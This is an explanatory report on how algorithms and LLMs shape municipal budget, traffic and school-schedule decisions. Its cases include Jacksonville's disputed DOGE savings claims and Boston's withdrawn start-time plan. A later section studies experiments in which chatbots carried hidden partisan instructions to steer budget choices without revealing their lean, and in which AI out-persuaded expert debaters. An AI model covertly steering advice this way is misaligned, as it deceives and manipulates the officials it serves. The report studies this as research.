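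If an LLM produced the scores, the last check is to ask it again several times. LLMs usually choose words partly at random, so their answers can vary. Staff should start a new conversation each time, since an LLM may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation. Suppose four runs give youth centres 2 for economic benefit and a fifth gives 4, because the LLM counts what the teenagers may earn later. With the fifth run's scores, youth centres replace drains at the 60 percent weight. Averaging the five scores would hide the real problem, which is that nobody decided whether economic benefit includes future earnings.

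New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, requires this type of scoring to be repeatable (*Multi-criteria analysis*, 2025). But repeatable scores can still be wrong. An LLM with a consistent political lean may give the same slanted answer every time, and detecting that lean requires a different test.

### When adding scores misleads

The calculation assumes that each bid is worth the same whatever else the city funds. But if the bus lanes run along the potholed roads, they might be worth only half as much without resurfacing. At the 40 percent weight, the combined score for youth centres, bus lanes and drains would then fall from 18.4 to 15.4, and the package would drop from first place to fifth. Bids can also overlap: if youth centres and police overtime both reduce trouble in the evenings, adding their scores counts some of the benefit twice.

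With only seven sets, staff can score each set as a whole. For large programmes, the 2026 Green Book similarly rejects dividing a portfolio's social value among its individual projects, in a passage quoted in Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*.

Bids of different sizes cause another problem, because a score from 0 to 10 often reflects how worthwhile a project is, not how much of it the city would get. Suppose the police department splits its $4 million bid into four bids of $1 million, one for each district, and each keeps the original scores of 6 and 5. At the 60 percent weight, together they score 4 × 5.6 = 22.4 points instead of 5.6. The software would now fund all four, along with bus lanes and drains, and drop the roads. It would also fund all four at 40 percent, so the police would get the whole $4 million at either weight without offering the city anything new.

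Dividing each score by its bid's cost doesn't solve this, because the small bids would look even better. Staff need to score the amount of benefit, for example how many homes the drains would protect from flooding. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* leaves cost out of the scoring and weighting, then compares cost with benefit afterwards. This also avoids counting cost against an expensive bid twice, once in its score and again through the budget limit.

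### Florida's savings claims in Jacksonville

Claims of past waste need similar checks. In January 2026, Florida's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary task force that Governor Ron DeSantis created, published its review of 13 cities and counties. Florida DOGE's *Report on Local Government Spending* (2026) lists AI among its review methods but doesn't attribute any of its Jacksonville findings to AI.

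Accounts of AI's role differ. In the James Madison Institute's *Leading the DOGE Effort at the State Level* (December 2025), the task force's leader, Eric Soskin, wrote that it was still looking for opportunities to pilot AI reviews of municipal spending. The American Mind's *Florida's DOGE Is Delivering*, an article by a partner organisation, calls AI tools instrumental in the audits but doesn't mention Jacksonville. Jacksonville's case is therefore better evidence about how to check savings claims than about AI's accuracy.

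Florida's chief financial officer, Blaise Ingoglia, claimed in September 2025 that Jacksonville was overspending by $199 million. The council's auditor, Kim Taylor, could not find that amount in the state's DOGE report, according to Jacksonville Today's *Florida DOGE report raises questions for City Council* (2026). Three council members thought the items listed in the report came to about $90 million, while WOKV's *State DOGE report findings generate mixed reactions among city leaders* put them at up to $63 million.

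The $199 million probably comes from a formula rather than a sum of items. Ingoglia's office takes a local government's 2019-20 general fund, raises it for population growth and inflation, and calls any spending above the result wasteful. With the report's inflation rate of 26 percent, this formula gives Jacksonville between $170 million and $224 million of "waste", depending on which of the report's two population figures is used. Ron Salem, who chairs the council's DOGE committee, suggested that the total might instead include a $105 million plan for electric vehicles. That would also bring the total to about $199 million, since one member put the other items at about $94 million, but the city had neither adopted the plan nor spent the money.

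A growth formula can't show whether spending rose because of waste or because the city decided to spend more on police. The Jacksonville Council Auditor's Office (2026) calculated that population growth and inflation would account for a rise of about 30 percent in personnel costs over four years. General fund salaries rose by about 42 percent in the sheriff's office and the fire department, but by only 22 percent in other departments. Salem said spending outside public safety was excessive even after allowing for growth and inflation. The salary figures don't support that claim, though they cover only part of the budget.

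The auditors also checked the individual claims, with mixed results:

| State's claim | Auditors' reply |
|---|---|
| A hologram of the mayor at the airport cost nearly $75,000 | Payments came to $66,302 |
| A youth organisation received a $27,000 grant | It received $90,339, from a different grant programme |
| A one-mile sidewalk cost $7.5 million, against a typical $900,000 | Possibly a planned project that includes building a bridge |
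| A capital plan had $54 million more for bike lanes and sidewalks than for fire and rescue | Not reproducible; the largest gap they found was $12 million |
| Excessive overtime cost more than $500,000 | Hours broadly confirmed, but not how the state reached the dollar figure |
| An arts organisation received $480,000 | Confirmed, at $480,356 |

The errors went in both directions, so they don't show that the state inflated every number. Several came from comparing unlike things. For the bike lanes, the auditors suspected that the state had included money from earlier years. Such money stays in the listed total for recurring sidewalk projects but drops out for finished fire stations.

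A report can also give the correct amount but a misleading description of the spending. The report linked the arts grant to a programme for young people in the justice system. The organisation told the council that this programme costs $11,100 a year and that a private foundation pays for all of it. A checker could confirm the $480,356 payment in a ledger, but would need the grant's own accounts to see how the money was spent.

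Corrections don't always reach later readers. In July 2026, five months after the auditors' reply, Huyer and Lynch (2026) repeated the $54 million claim in *Florida's DOGE Has Promoted Government Efficiency Under DeSantis* without mentioning the auditors' doubts.

Their article also describes a clearer use of AI, in Manatee County. For $4,900, the company Promota.ai searched about $5 billion of transactions and budgets and found $15 million to $50 million in annual "savings opportunities". The range is wide, and nobody seems to have published an independent check. The county's auditors could check the largest items first to see which ones the county has stopped paying for.

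Two favourable accounts of another AI review, in Lee County's schools, give very different figures. Huyer and Lynch report projected savings of $5 million to $10 million for the coming year, while The American Mind reports up to $80 million from contracts and more than $8 million from cutting 170 positions. The larger figure may cover several years or include contracts the district can't cancel. A school board member should ask for a list of the contracts and their end dates before counting any of the savings in a budget.

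## How a recommendation travels from the software to the mayor

Each recommendation in the worked examples came with a runner-up, a margin of error and a weight at which the answer changes. A mayor rarely sees any of these, because several people shorten the advice before it reaches her, usually for good reasons. She may receive a single recommendation with no sign that there was a choice to make.

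### Two proposals on their way up

Take the junction from the earlier example. Suppose the side street with the buses now gets 29 seconds of green and the software proposes 18. The budget proposal is the $10 million package of roads, bus lanes and flood drains. Each reader might receive something like this:

| Reader | Signal proposal | Budget proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer or budget analyst | Side green from 29 s to 18 s; vehicle delay down 20%, person delay up 5% | Package comes first at a 60% weight and in 67% of tests with altered scores; youth centres replace roads below a 46% weight |
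| Department head | "Delay down 20%" | The package and two runners-up |
| Budget office or city manager | Nothing, because the change needs no money | "Recommended: roads, bus lanes, drains" |
| Mayor | "We retimed 40 signals this year" | "Best value for $10 million" |
| Council | A line in an annual report | Three items in the proposed budget |

The engineer leaves the word "vehicle" out of "vehicle delay" because everyone in his office knows what the software measures. His department head may not know, and without that word a change that delays the average traveller seems to help everybody. The engineer may never have had a figure for person delay, since software that minimises vehicle delay doesn't need to report one. In that case, his own knowledge of the street is the only source of information about the bus passengers.

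The uncertainty is cut from the budget proposal first, because test results are hard to fit on one page. The runner-up packages are cut next. The proposal also omits the weight used, although the chosen package is "best value" only at some weights. The city manager then adds the word "recommended", which makes the package the default. A mayor who agrees only has to sign, but one who prefers youth centres has to ask for more work. The next section covers experiments on how strongly people follow such advice.

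A council member who would have chosen 40 percent therefore doesn't know that anyone chose 60. To fund the youth centres, she has to propose an amendment and name something to cut, while no one has to defend the roads. One more sentence in the briefing would have helped her: "Youth centres replace roads if social need counts for more than 54 percent."

The order of a list can also affect which items the mayor discusses. If the software lists 30 possible cuts from largest to smallest and the mayor's meeting lasts an hour, she may discuss the first six and approve the rest together. The smallest cuts then get little attention, even if one of them closes the only library in a neighbourhood.

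### Why most signal changes never reach the mayor

Retiming a traffic signal usually needs no contract, new money or vote, so it doesn't have to go to the mayor, and few mayors would want to review every change. A retiming tends to reach the mayor when it needs a capital purchase, when residents complain or when her staff want a result to announce. Changes that slightly inconvenience many people can easily go through without any of these happening. A bus passenger who waits ten seconds longer, for example, probably won't notice or complain.

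But small changes add up. Suppose a bus route crosses 12 main roads at junctions like the one in the example, and each gets the same change. Every bus takes about two minutes longer in each direction. With ten buses an hour each way, the operator needs roughly one more bus to keep the timetable. It may ask for the money in the next budget, and nobody is likely to connect the request with the signal changes. The city has slowed its buses without anyone deciding to, perhaps against the council's own transport policy.

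Refusals can also add up to a policy. To protect bus priority, Greater Manchester's engineers turned down many of Google's proposals, but a mayor who saw only the accepted changes wouldn't know they had done so. A yearly total of the green time that bus routes, pedestrian crossings and main roads gained or lost would show her the combined effect of accepting some proposals and refusing others.

### What Boston's school algorithm optimised

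Boston's attempt to change its school start times in 2017 is a rare case in which the whole path of a computed recommendation became public. That year the school district held a competition for better ways to plan its bus routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won, made up of professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

Their first task was to plan the routes. The district used their plan, cut about 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman's essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). But Martin told Route Fifty, in *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses with an Algorithm* (2019), that even the most powerful computers can't find a perfect solution for a district of Boston's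 size.

The second task was to choose when each school starts, which affects the cost of busing. Suppose six schools need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses. If two start at 7:30, two at 8:30 and two at 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all six, as long as they can get from one school to the next in time. Most Boston parents wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but the district could not give everyone that time without paying for many more buses.

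The schedule was meant to meet several goals:

- let high school students start later, because research links later starts to better sleep and health;
- get young children home before dark, with fewer dismissals after 4 pm;
- give racial groups more equal access to the popular start times;
- protect special education programmes;
- avoid raising transport costs, and if possible lower them.

Goodman says the new start times could save up to $15 million a year. The district said it would put the money back into the schools, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018).

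The algorithm produced a schedule in about half an hour, a job that had taken staff several weeks. The district's operations chief, John Hanlon, spoke of 1.8 octodecillion possible arrangements, which is the number of ways to give each of 120 schools one of three start times (3^120). Parents could see from this figure why the district used a computer, but not how many of the schedules were workable or why officials preferred this one.

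### The protest and the withdrawal

The School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, approved the policy on 6 December 2017. Families saw what it meant for them only the following evening, when the list of new times for each school came out. The district had held 17 community meetings over 18 months and received more than 10,000 survey responses, but Goodman writes that the meetings had not made clear how the plan would change individual children's days.

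The computer-generated schedule would have given 105 of Boston's 125 schools new times, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). The share of high schools starting after 8 am would have risen from 27 to 94 percent, while 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. Mendell Elementary School would have sent children home at 1:55 pm instead of 4:10. One father there feared that his five-year-old would spend 11 hours a day at school and in after-school care.

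The Henderson School's new start time is harder to explain. The school teaches children with serious medical and behavioural needs alongside other pupils, from kindergarten to the end of high school. The district wanted high schools to start later and had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. Even so, the Henderson's start moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One parent asked whether anybody had considered taking the school out of the calculation. A person checking the list against the district's promises could have caught this before publication. Afterwards, the district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers, but offered no way to request a new calculation for one school.

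More than 80 people signed up to complain at the committee's meeting on 13 December. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer and said any change to start times would affect most schools. A single mother of five said she couldn't afford after-school care and asked who would pay for it, GBH reported in *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017).

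The district's public message also left out some of the uncertainty. In a statement a few days earlier, Chang had cited an "abundance of research" that students did better when secondary schools started later and elementary schools earlier. The evidence for teenagers was strong, but at the meeting he and committee members acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children's education.

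Protesters also went directly to Mayor Marty Walsh at a Christmas tree lighting. There, councillor Matt O'Malley said he would join Michelle Wu, then council president and later mayor, in voting against the entire school budget unless the district changed or delayed the plan (Universal Hub's *Start-time protesters greet mayor, Santa in West Roxbury*). The councillors did not set the start times, but they could use their budget votes to pressure those who did.

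On 15 December Chang still called the policy sound. He withdrew it a week later, 16 days after the committee's vote, and wrote to families that the changes had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). The district kept the new bus routes.

### A conflict of values or a well-organised minority?

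One interpretation is that the algorithm made an existing conflict visible. Boston had always traded teenagers' sleep against bus costs and young children's afternoons, but few parents had thought about it. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) argued that the algorithm had intensified the conflict by making the choices so clear, and that no amount of computing power could have settled it.

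The other view is that Boston lost a good plan because the best-organised parents opposed it. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, moved towards this view. He had co-signed a Globe article that blamed the city's political process, and had celebrated when the district dropped the plan. The modellers then showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15 percent of families are white. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he concluded that the new schedule was better for most people and that the families who gained from it had probably paid less attention.

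But the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and two other groups also opposed the plan. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so they would find it hardest to collect a child at 1:55 or pay for care. The groups wrote that the mayor, the committee and the district should have dealt with these questions before approving the changes.

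The two sides' figures differ because they cover different groups of children. Across all ages, the plan gave about 54 percent of students in each major racial group a start between 8 and 9 am. Previously, white students had the highest share, at 39 percent. The civil rights groups calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start outside that hour. The good overall average must therefore be due in large part to the high school students.

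According to GBH's figures, the share of elementary pupils starting before 8 am would rise from 10 percent of white pupils, 27 percent of Latino pupils and 31 percent of Black pupils to just under half of each group. White families stood to lose the most compared with their existing times, which fits the photograph. Black and Latino families with young children also stood to lose, and many had less money to adapt.

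The first interpretation therefore seems stronger, though the protesters weren't a fair sample of parents. Nobody asked all families what they thought of the finished schedule. The earlier survey was about which times they preferred, so it can't show whether a quiet majority would have accepted the plan.

The public debate also had no second plan to compare with the first. Ito writes that the modellers could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30. Suppose limiting any school's change to one hour had cost $5 million of the $15 million in savings. The committee could then have decided whether sparing 17 schools a two-hour shift was worth $5 million. But the limit would also have preserved more of the old advantages, and Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity.

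### San Francisco's thousands of schedules

Delarue and Martin, with Zhen Lian, later changed how officials received the advice. After California passed a law requiring later starts for older students, San Francisco's school district asked for help in December 2020. In Boston, each run of the algorithm had taken 30 minutes. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the team used a simpler estimate of bus costs for San Francisco, which let the algorithm produce a schedule in tens of seconds.

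The team reduced the possible schedules to a few thousand good ones and put them in a spreadsheet. Officials could tick boxes for the constraints they cared about and see the best remaining options. They no longer had to accept or reject a single answer, or wait for the modellers whenever somebody asked "what if?" According to Lian's earlier summary of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the underlying problem is that policymakers understand the goals but can't do the calculation, and the researchers who can do it don't know enough about the local situation.

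By April 2021, the district had assigned its schools to three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, which saved nearly $5.5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes.

This is encouraging, but San Francisco's circumstances differed from Boston's. San Francisco had to comply with a state law, and its pupils were learning online during the pandemic, so families would have had to rebuild their routines anyway. The evidence also comes mainly from the modellers. The better tool probably helped, though nobody can say how much of the success was due to it.

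### Managing by dashboard

A mayor can also receive advice without anyone making a recommendation. A dashboard displays selected figures, and the selection suggests what deserves attention.

The most influential example is CompStat, which the New York police commissioner William Bratton launched in 1994. Precinct commanders mapped crimes as they happened and had to defend their response at weekly meetings. Murders in the city fell by 65 percent, from 1,927 in 1993 to 673 in 2000. Criminologists still dispute how much of the fall was due to CompStat, and there is credible evidence that some precincts manipulated their statistics. Appel (2026) acknowledges both points in *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Manhattan Institute that favours wider use of AI.

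A police commander who has to answer for burglaries at a weekly meeting will pay attention to them. But he may also be tempted to record some as lesser offences, which lowers the figure on the chart just as preventing them would. Traffic engineers could be tempted in a similar way. If the mayor's screen shows vehicle delay at 50 main junctions, they can improve every figure by taking green time from side streets that aren't on the screen.

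Seoul's "digital mayor's office", which dates from 2017, is a large dashboard in the mayor's own office with live information on matters such as traffic, air quality and emergencies. This could clearly help during a flood or a major fire. In an ordinary week, however, a live screen draws attention to problems that change by the minute. A red traffic reading at 8:15 can prompt a phone call, but there may be no figure for the benefits of a youth centre, which may take years to appear.

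Even an accurate figure can be hard to interpret. New York's fire department used software called FireCast to choose buildings for inspection, and flagged about 15 percent of the city's buildings as high-risk. Appel reports as a success that 16 percent of fires were in buildings that inspectors had visited in the previous 90 days. A mayor can't tell whether 16 percent is good without knowing what share of all buildings inspectors had visited in that time. If it was 2 percent, the software was very good at finding dangerous buildings, but if it was 15 percent, it did hardly better than chance. The figure is also ambiguous because a fire soon after an inspection shows both that the software identified a risky building and that the visit didn't prevent the fire.

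### What human advisers do too

Mayors received selected and simplified advice long before AI. A consultant who studies a new bridge for the transport department may hope for a contract to design it. A developer's lobbyist will bring the traffic count that makes the new shopping centre look harmless. City staff select figures too, as in Jacksonville's report on the value of each tax dollar. Hidden technical choices also predate AI. Engineers who used Webster's formula to minimise vehicle delay counted a full bus as one vehicle.

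A budget analyst might compare five packages in an afternoon, while software can compare thousands and an LLM can write a convincing memo for each. The mayor has no more time to read them, so more of the selection happens before she sees anything, even if she doesn't use AI herself. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, avoids AI personally while his government adopts it, according to McDonough (2026), in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* AI advice can still reach such a mayor through his staff.

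Software can also seem more neutral than a person, because a mayor expects a lobbyist to take sides but sees no client behind a computer's ranked list. Chang told Boston's parents that the new times would be more racially balanced because race "was not used as a factor". Goodman describes a model that optimised for a smaller gap between white and minority students. They could both be partly right if the district measured racial balance without giving the algorithm each child's race, but parents couldn't tell which goal the software had been set. The plan soon drew protests despite its apparent neutrality. Protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms", although officials had chosen the goals.

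The third difference is that one model can advise many cities. If 100 budget directors each misjudge next year's sales tax, some will guess high and others low, and a mayor who compares her forecast with her neighbours' may notice a problem. If all 100 rely on the same model, they can all be wrong in the same direction, and the neighbours' forecasts will seem to confirm hers. Large consulting firms and standard engineering manuals already spread the same assumptions among cities. An LLM could spread them faster and into more kinds of decision, often without a contract that a council would vote on.

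Staff can rerun software with a different weight and see exactly what changes, which they can't do with a consultant. But software can't be held accountable for the result. In June 2018, six months after withdrawing the start times, Chang announced that he was leaving three years into a five-year contract. WBUR's *Boston Public Schools Superintendent Tommy Chang Stepping Down* (2018) listed the plan among his controversial decisions. The MIT team kept working with the district on its buses.

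## What experiments show about biased advice and budget decisions

In the closest experiment to a mayor taking budget advice from a chatbot, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary Americans to act as mayor and divide some leftover city money. Each participant had an LLM adviser, and for most of them it had a secret political lean. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* was published in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

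### Playing mayor with a partisan adviser

The researchers recruited 299 adults online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each pretended to be the mayor of their city and divided the money, in whole percentages, among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. They sent this first allocation to a chatbot, read its feedback and had to exchange at least three messages with it. Then they set a final allocation.

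The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three advisers. All three ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and differed only in the hidden instructions that came with each message. The conservative version had to respond as a radical right-wing Republican who wanted more money for public safety and veterans. The liberal version had to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat who wanted more money for education and welfare. The neutral version had to respond as a neutral citizen. The partisan versions also had to avoid words that would reveal their politics, such as "Republican" or "liberal".

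No version of the chatbot was allowed to suggest exact numbers, and replies had to stay under six sentences. The chatbot could therefore only tell people which services mattered, and they worked out the amounts themselves. Real budget software usually proposes a figure, which might influence people more or give them something definite to dispute.

One Democrat began by giving 30 percent each to education and public safety and 20 percent each to welfare and veterans. When the chatbot put safety and veterans first, the participant objected that schools were already underfunded, then asked for more reasons. After reading them, the participant brought up the high suicide rate among veterans, and the chatbot agreed. In the final allocation, the participant moved ten percentage points from education to veterans. The change probably felt like the participant's own idea, because they were by then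 supplying arguments for it.

### How far the money moved

People moved towards the chatbot's lean even when it went against their own party. The table shows the average change between the first and final allocations for the two groups whose chatbot leaned towards the other party. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show roughly how much chance could have affected each average.

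| Share of the money | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 points (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 points (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 points (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 points (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 points (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 points (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 points (−4.4 to 0.7) |

The invented city in the worked example has $10 million to spend. If its mayor were a Democrat who changed her budget as much as the average participant, she would take about $570,000 from education and $270,000 from welfare, and add $550,000 for veterans and $300,000 for public safety. The confidence interval for the education cut runs from $240,000 to $900,000.

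Participants were dividing a leftover sum, and no department would lose staff because of their choice, so it would be wrong to apply the same percentages to a whole budget. A shift of 5.7 points in San José's $5.6 billion budget would be about $320 million, but wages, debts and contracts already commit most of a city's money.

Some people change their minds after any conversation, whatever the adviser's lean, so Fisher and colleagues compared each biased group with the neutral one. Among Democrats who used the conservative model, the changes for education and veterans clearly differed from those in the neutral group, but the changes for welfare and public safety could have been due to chance. Among Republicans who used the liberal model, the differences were statistically significant for education and public safety, just short of significant for welfare, and far from significant for veterans'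 services. Of the 16 comparisons, including those where the chatbot shared the participant's politics, 12 were statistically significant. The influence is therefore fairly well established, but the dollar amounts above include whatever change a neutral adviser would also have produced.

A second task showed that even the neutral model could change people's opinions. Participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, talked to the same version of the chatbot, and answered again. One possible topic was allowing apartment buildings in more areas, which American liberals tend to favour. The conservative model lowered both parties' support for the liberal topics compared with the neutral model. The liberal model had no extra effect because people in both parties already became more favourable after talking to the neutral one. A city could therefore be wrong to assume that a "neutral" setting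 has no influence.

### A difference of emphasis

To find out how the biased versions had influenced people, Fisher and colleagues used a newer LLM, GPT-4, to label the persuasion techniques in each budget conversation. All three versions mainly used the same techniques: appeals to values, oversimplified claims about consequences, appeals to authority, and repetition. The small differences between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

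The clear difference was in framing, meaning which aspects of a choice the chatbot emphasised. The conservative version talked more about security, health and safety than the neutral one did. The liberal version differed most from the neutral one in how it used fairness and economic arguments. The researchers checked 5 percent of the labels and agreed with about 95 percent of those. At least for the persuasion techniques, they checked only the labels GPT-4 had given and did not look for techniques it had missed.

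An aide who scans a chatbot's memo for loaded language would therefore probably find nothing wrong. It is reasonable to write that residents deserve to feel safe or that schools shape a city's future. The bias comes from including one point and leaving out the other. A better check is to list the services competing for the money and see whether the memo includes a case for each one.

Framing can also shift without instructions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested five families of LLMs, partly on writing summaries.

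*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* reports that, on average, the LLMs' output changed the sentiment of the original text in 26 percent of cases and gave more prominence to material from the beginning in 10 percent. People were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading an LLM's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. These were consumer choices, not budget decisions, but an aide who asks an LLM to summarise a 400-page budget still has good reason to compare the summary's tone with the original's.

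### Whether noticing the lean helped

At the end, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had seemed biased. About 54 percent of those with a biased version said it probably or definitely had. The appendix implies that about 15 percent of those with the neutral version thought so too. So people could tell the versions apart to some extent, but nearly half of those with a partisan chatbot did not identify it as biased.

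Noticing the bias made no significant difference to the results, but the analysis was poorly suited to detecting whether noticing it protects people. It seems to have tested whether people who noticed bias moved in a different direction overall, not whether they moved less towards their own chatbot's lean.

Suppose people who didn't notice the bias moved six points to the right with the conservative model and six to the left with the liberal one, while people who noticed it moved only three points each way. Noticing the bias would have halved its influence. But if equal numbers of people used each model, the average movement would be zero both for those who noticed and for those who didn't, so the analysis would show no effect of noticing.

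The researchers also warn that the sample may have been too small, and random assignment did not determine who noticed the bias. The safest conclusion is that a mayor shouldn't rely on her own alertness to protect her, though the study doesn't show that alertness is useless.

### How a real mayor differs from the volunteers

The participants were lay people who decided in one sitting. They had no budget staff or anyone else to ask whether the schools needed the money, and no council would question them afterwards. A real mayor usually knows her city's finances and has made promises to voters, so a few polite messages may sway her less. But she also decides on many small items about which she has no firm opinion, and on those she may be swayed about as easily as the participants were.

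The mayor's staff and council might correct a biased proposal, or they might not notice the bias. A budget that gives veterans 25 percent instead of 20 doesn't look like a mistake. The finance office would check that the total is right, and the council would debate the proposal without knowing that the mayor had started from a different one.

The model was already old when the study appeared, and the researchers had told it to take a radical position. The experiment therefore shows what a biased adviser can do, but it doesn't measure how biased the chatbots that cities use today are. A newer model might refuse such an instruction or follow it more subtly. The researchers measured only the immediate effect and had no group with a biased human adviser, so the results can't show whether a partisan budget director would have influenced people as much.

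### Do officials follow software too readily?

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead an official to accept a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when they know it is more accurate than human judgement. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), earlier studies found that people more often rely too much on decision software when the task is complex and time is short. Both conditions are common in the last weeks before a budget deadline.

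Experiments on public-sector decisions give less support to the idea that people simply obey computers. In a series of experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

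In the second Dutch experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice that fits what they already believe and question advice that doesn't. It happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination then, so the result doesn't show that officials are generally immune to these biases.

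An experiment with 124 Dutch police officers also found little sign of automation bias. The officers tended to trust a computer's recommendation when it matched their own judgement. Explaining how the software reached its recommendation did not make them trust it more.

Selective adherence could affect how a mayor reads the results of a spending search. If she already thinks the parks department is wasteful, she may accept a list of its suspicious payments at once but ask for a second check of the police department's list. The software could treat both departments equally and still contribute to an unequal result. This problem is hard to find by testing the software, because it arises when someone reads the output.

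Different tasks may explain why the Dutch experiments seem to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that people moved towards advice from the other side. The Dutch participants judged a person on the basis of a fixed prediction, while the American participants could question the chatbot and change their allocation by a few points. People may reject a conclusion they dislike but still compromise a little in a conversation, especially when they are dividing spare money among four good causes.

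None of these experiments tested elected politicians. Politicians may be harder to persuade because they hold firmer views, or more selective about advice because they have public positions to defend. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

### AI against champion debaters

Newer models can be very persuasive when someone instructs them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with either a person or an AI, without knowing which, then rated it again.

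The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional charity canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

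In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, that number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching.

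The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no connection with whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Accuracy varied widely between AI models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. At ten minutes per claim, a mayor's staff would need about six hours to check 37 claims and two hours to check 12.

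### What this means for private advice

These results don't show that a chatbot will try to persuade a mayor who asks it for help. The researchers told the AI models to change people's minds, while a mayor's aide usually asks for a summary or a list of options. The experiments also didn't test persuaders whom the participants already knew, and a mayor may give more weight to a budget director she has trusted for years than to any chatbot.

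The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). A mayor should therefore be somewhat harder to persuade than the average participant on a subject she knows well, although the AI kept most of its advantage even among better-informed people.

The danger is greater if somebody has given the adviser an aim, for example through hidden instructions like those in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. In a private chat, the mayor may read dozens of claims for one option and none for the other, whereas in a public hearing the council can hear opponents answer the AI's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test budget decisions or advice with a hidden aim, so this conclusion combines findings from two studies and is not a result of either.

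Most of the effect faded within months. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

That is reassuring for public opinion, but less so for budgets. A mayor might settle her proposal the day after she talks to the chatbot, and the budget then applies for a year. If the proposal includes a bridge, the city may be repaying the loan for decades after she has forgotten the arguments for building the bridge.

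### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is a label stating that AI wrote the advice. Hackenburg and colleagues report that research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive. Everyone in the mayor experiment knew their adviser was an AI, and many still followed its lean. A label is still useful because it can remind the mayor to ask who checked the figures, but it doesn't show her which way the advice leans.

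A more specific warning might work better, such as telling the mayor that the model favoured police spending in the city's own tests. Fisher and colleagues gave no such warning, so their results can't show whether it would have helped. Even with one, the mayor would have to guess how far to adjust. If the model had moved her by five points and she corrected by ten, she would end up with a five-point bias in the other direction.

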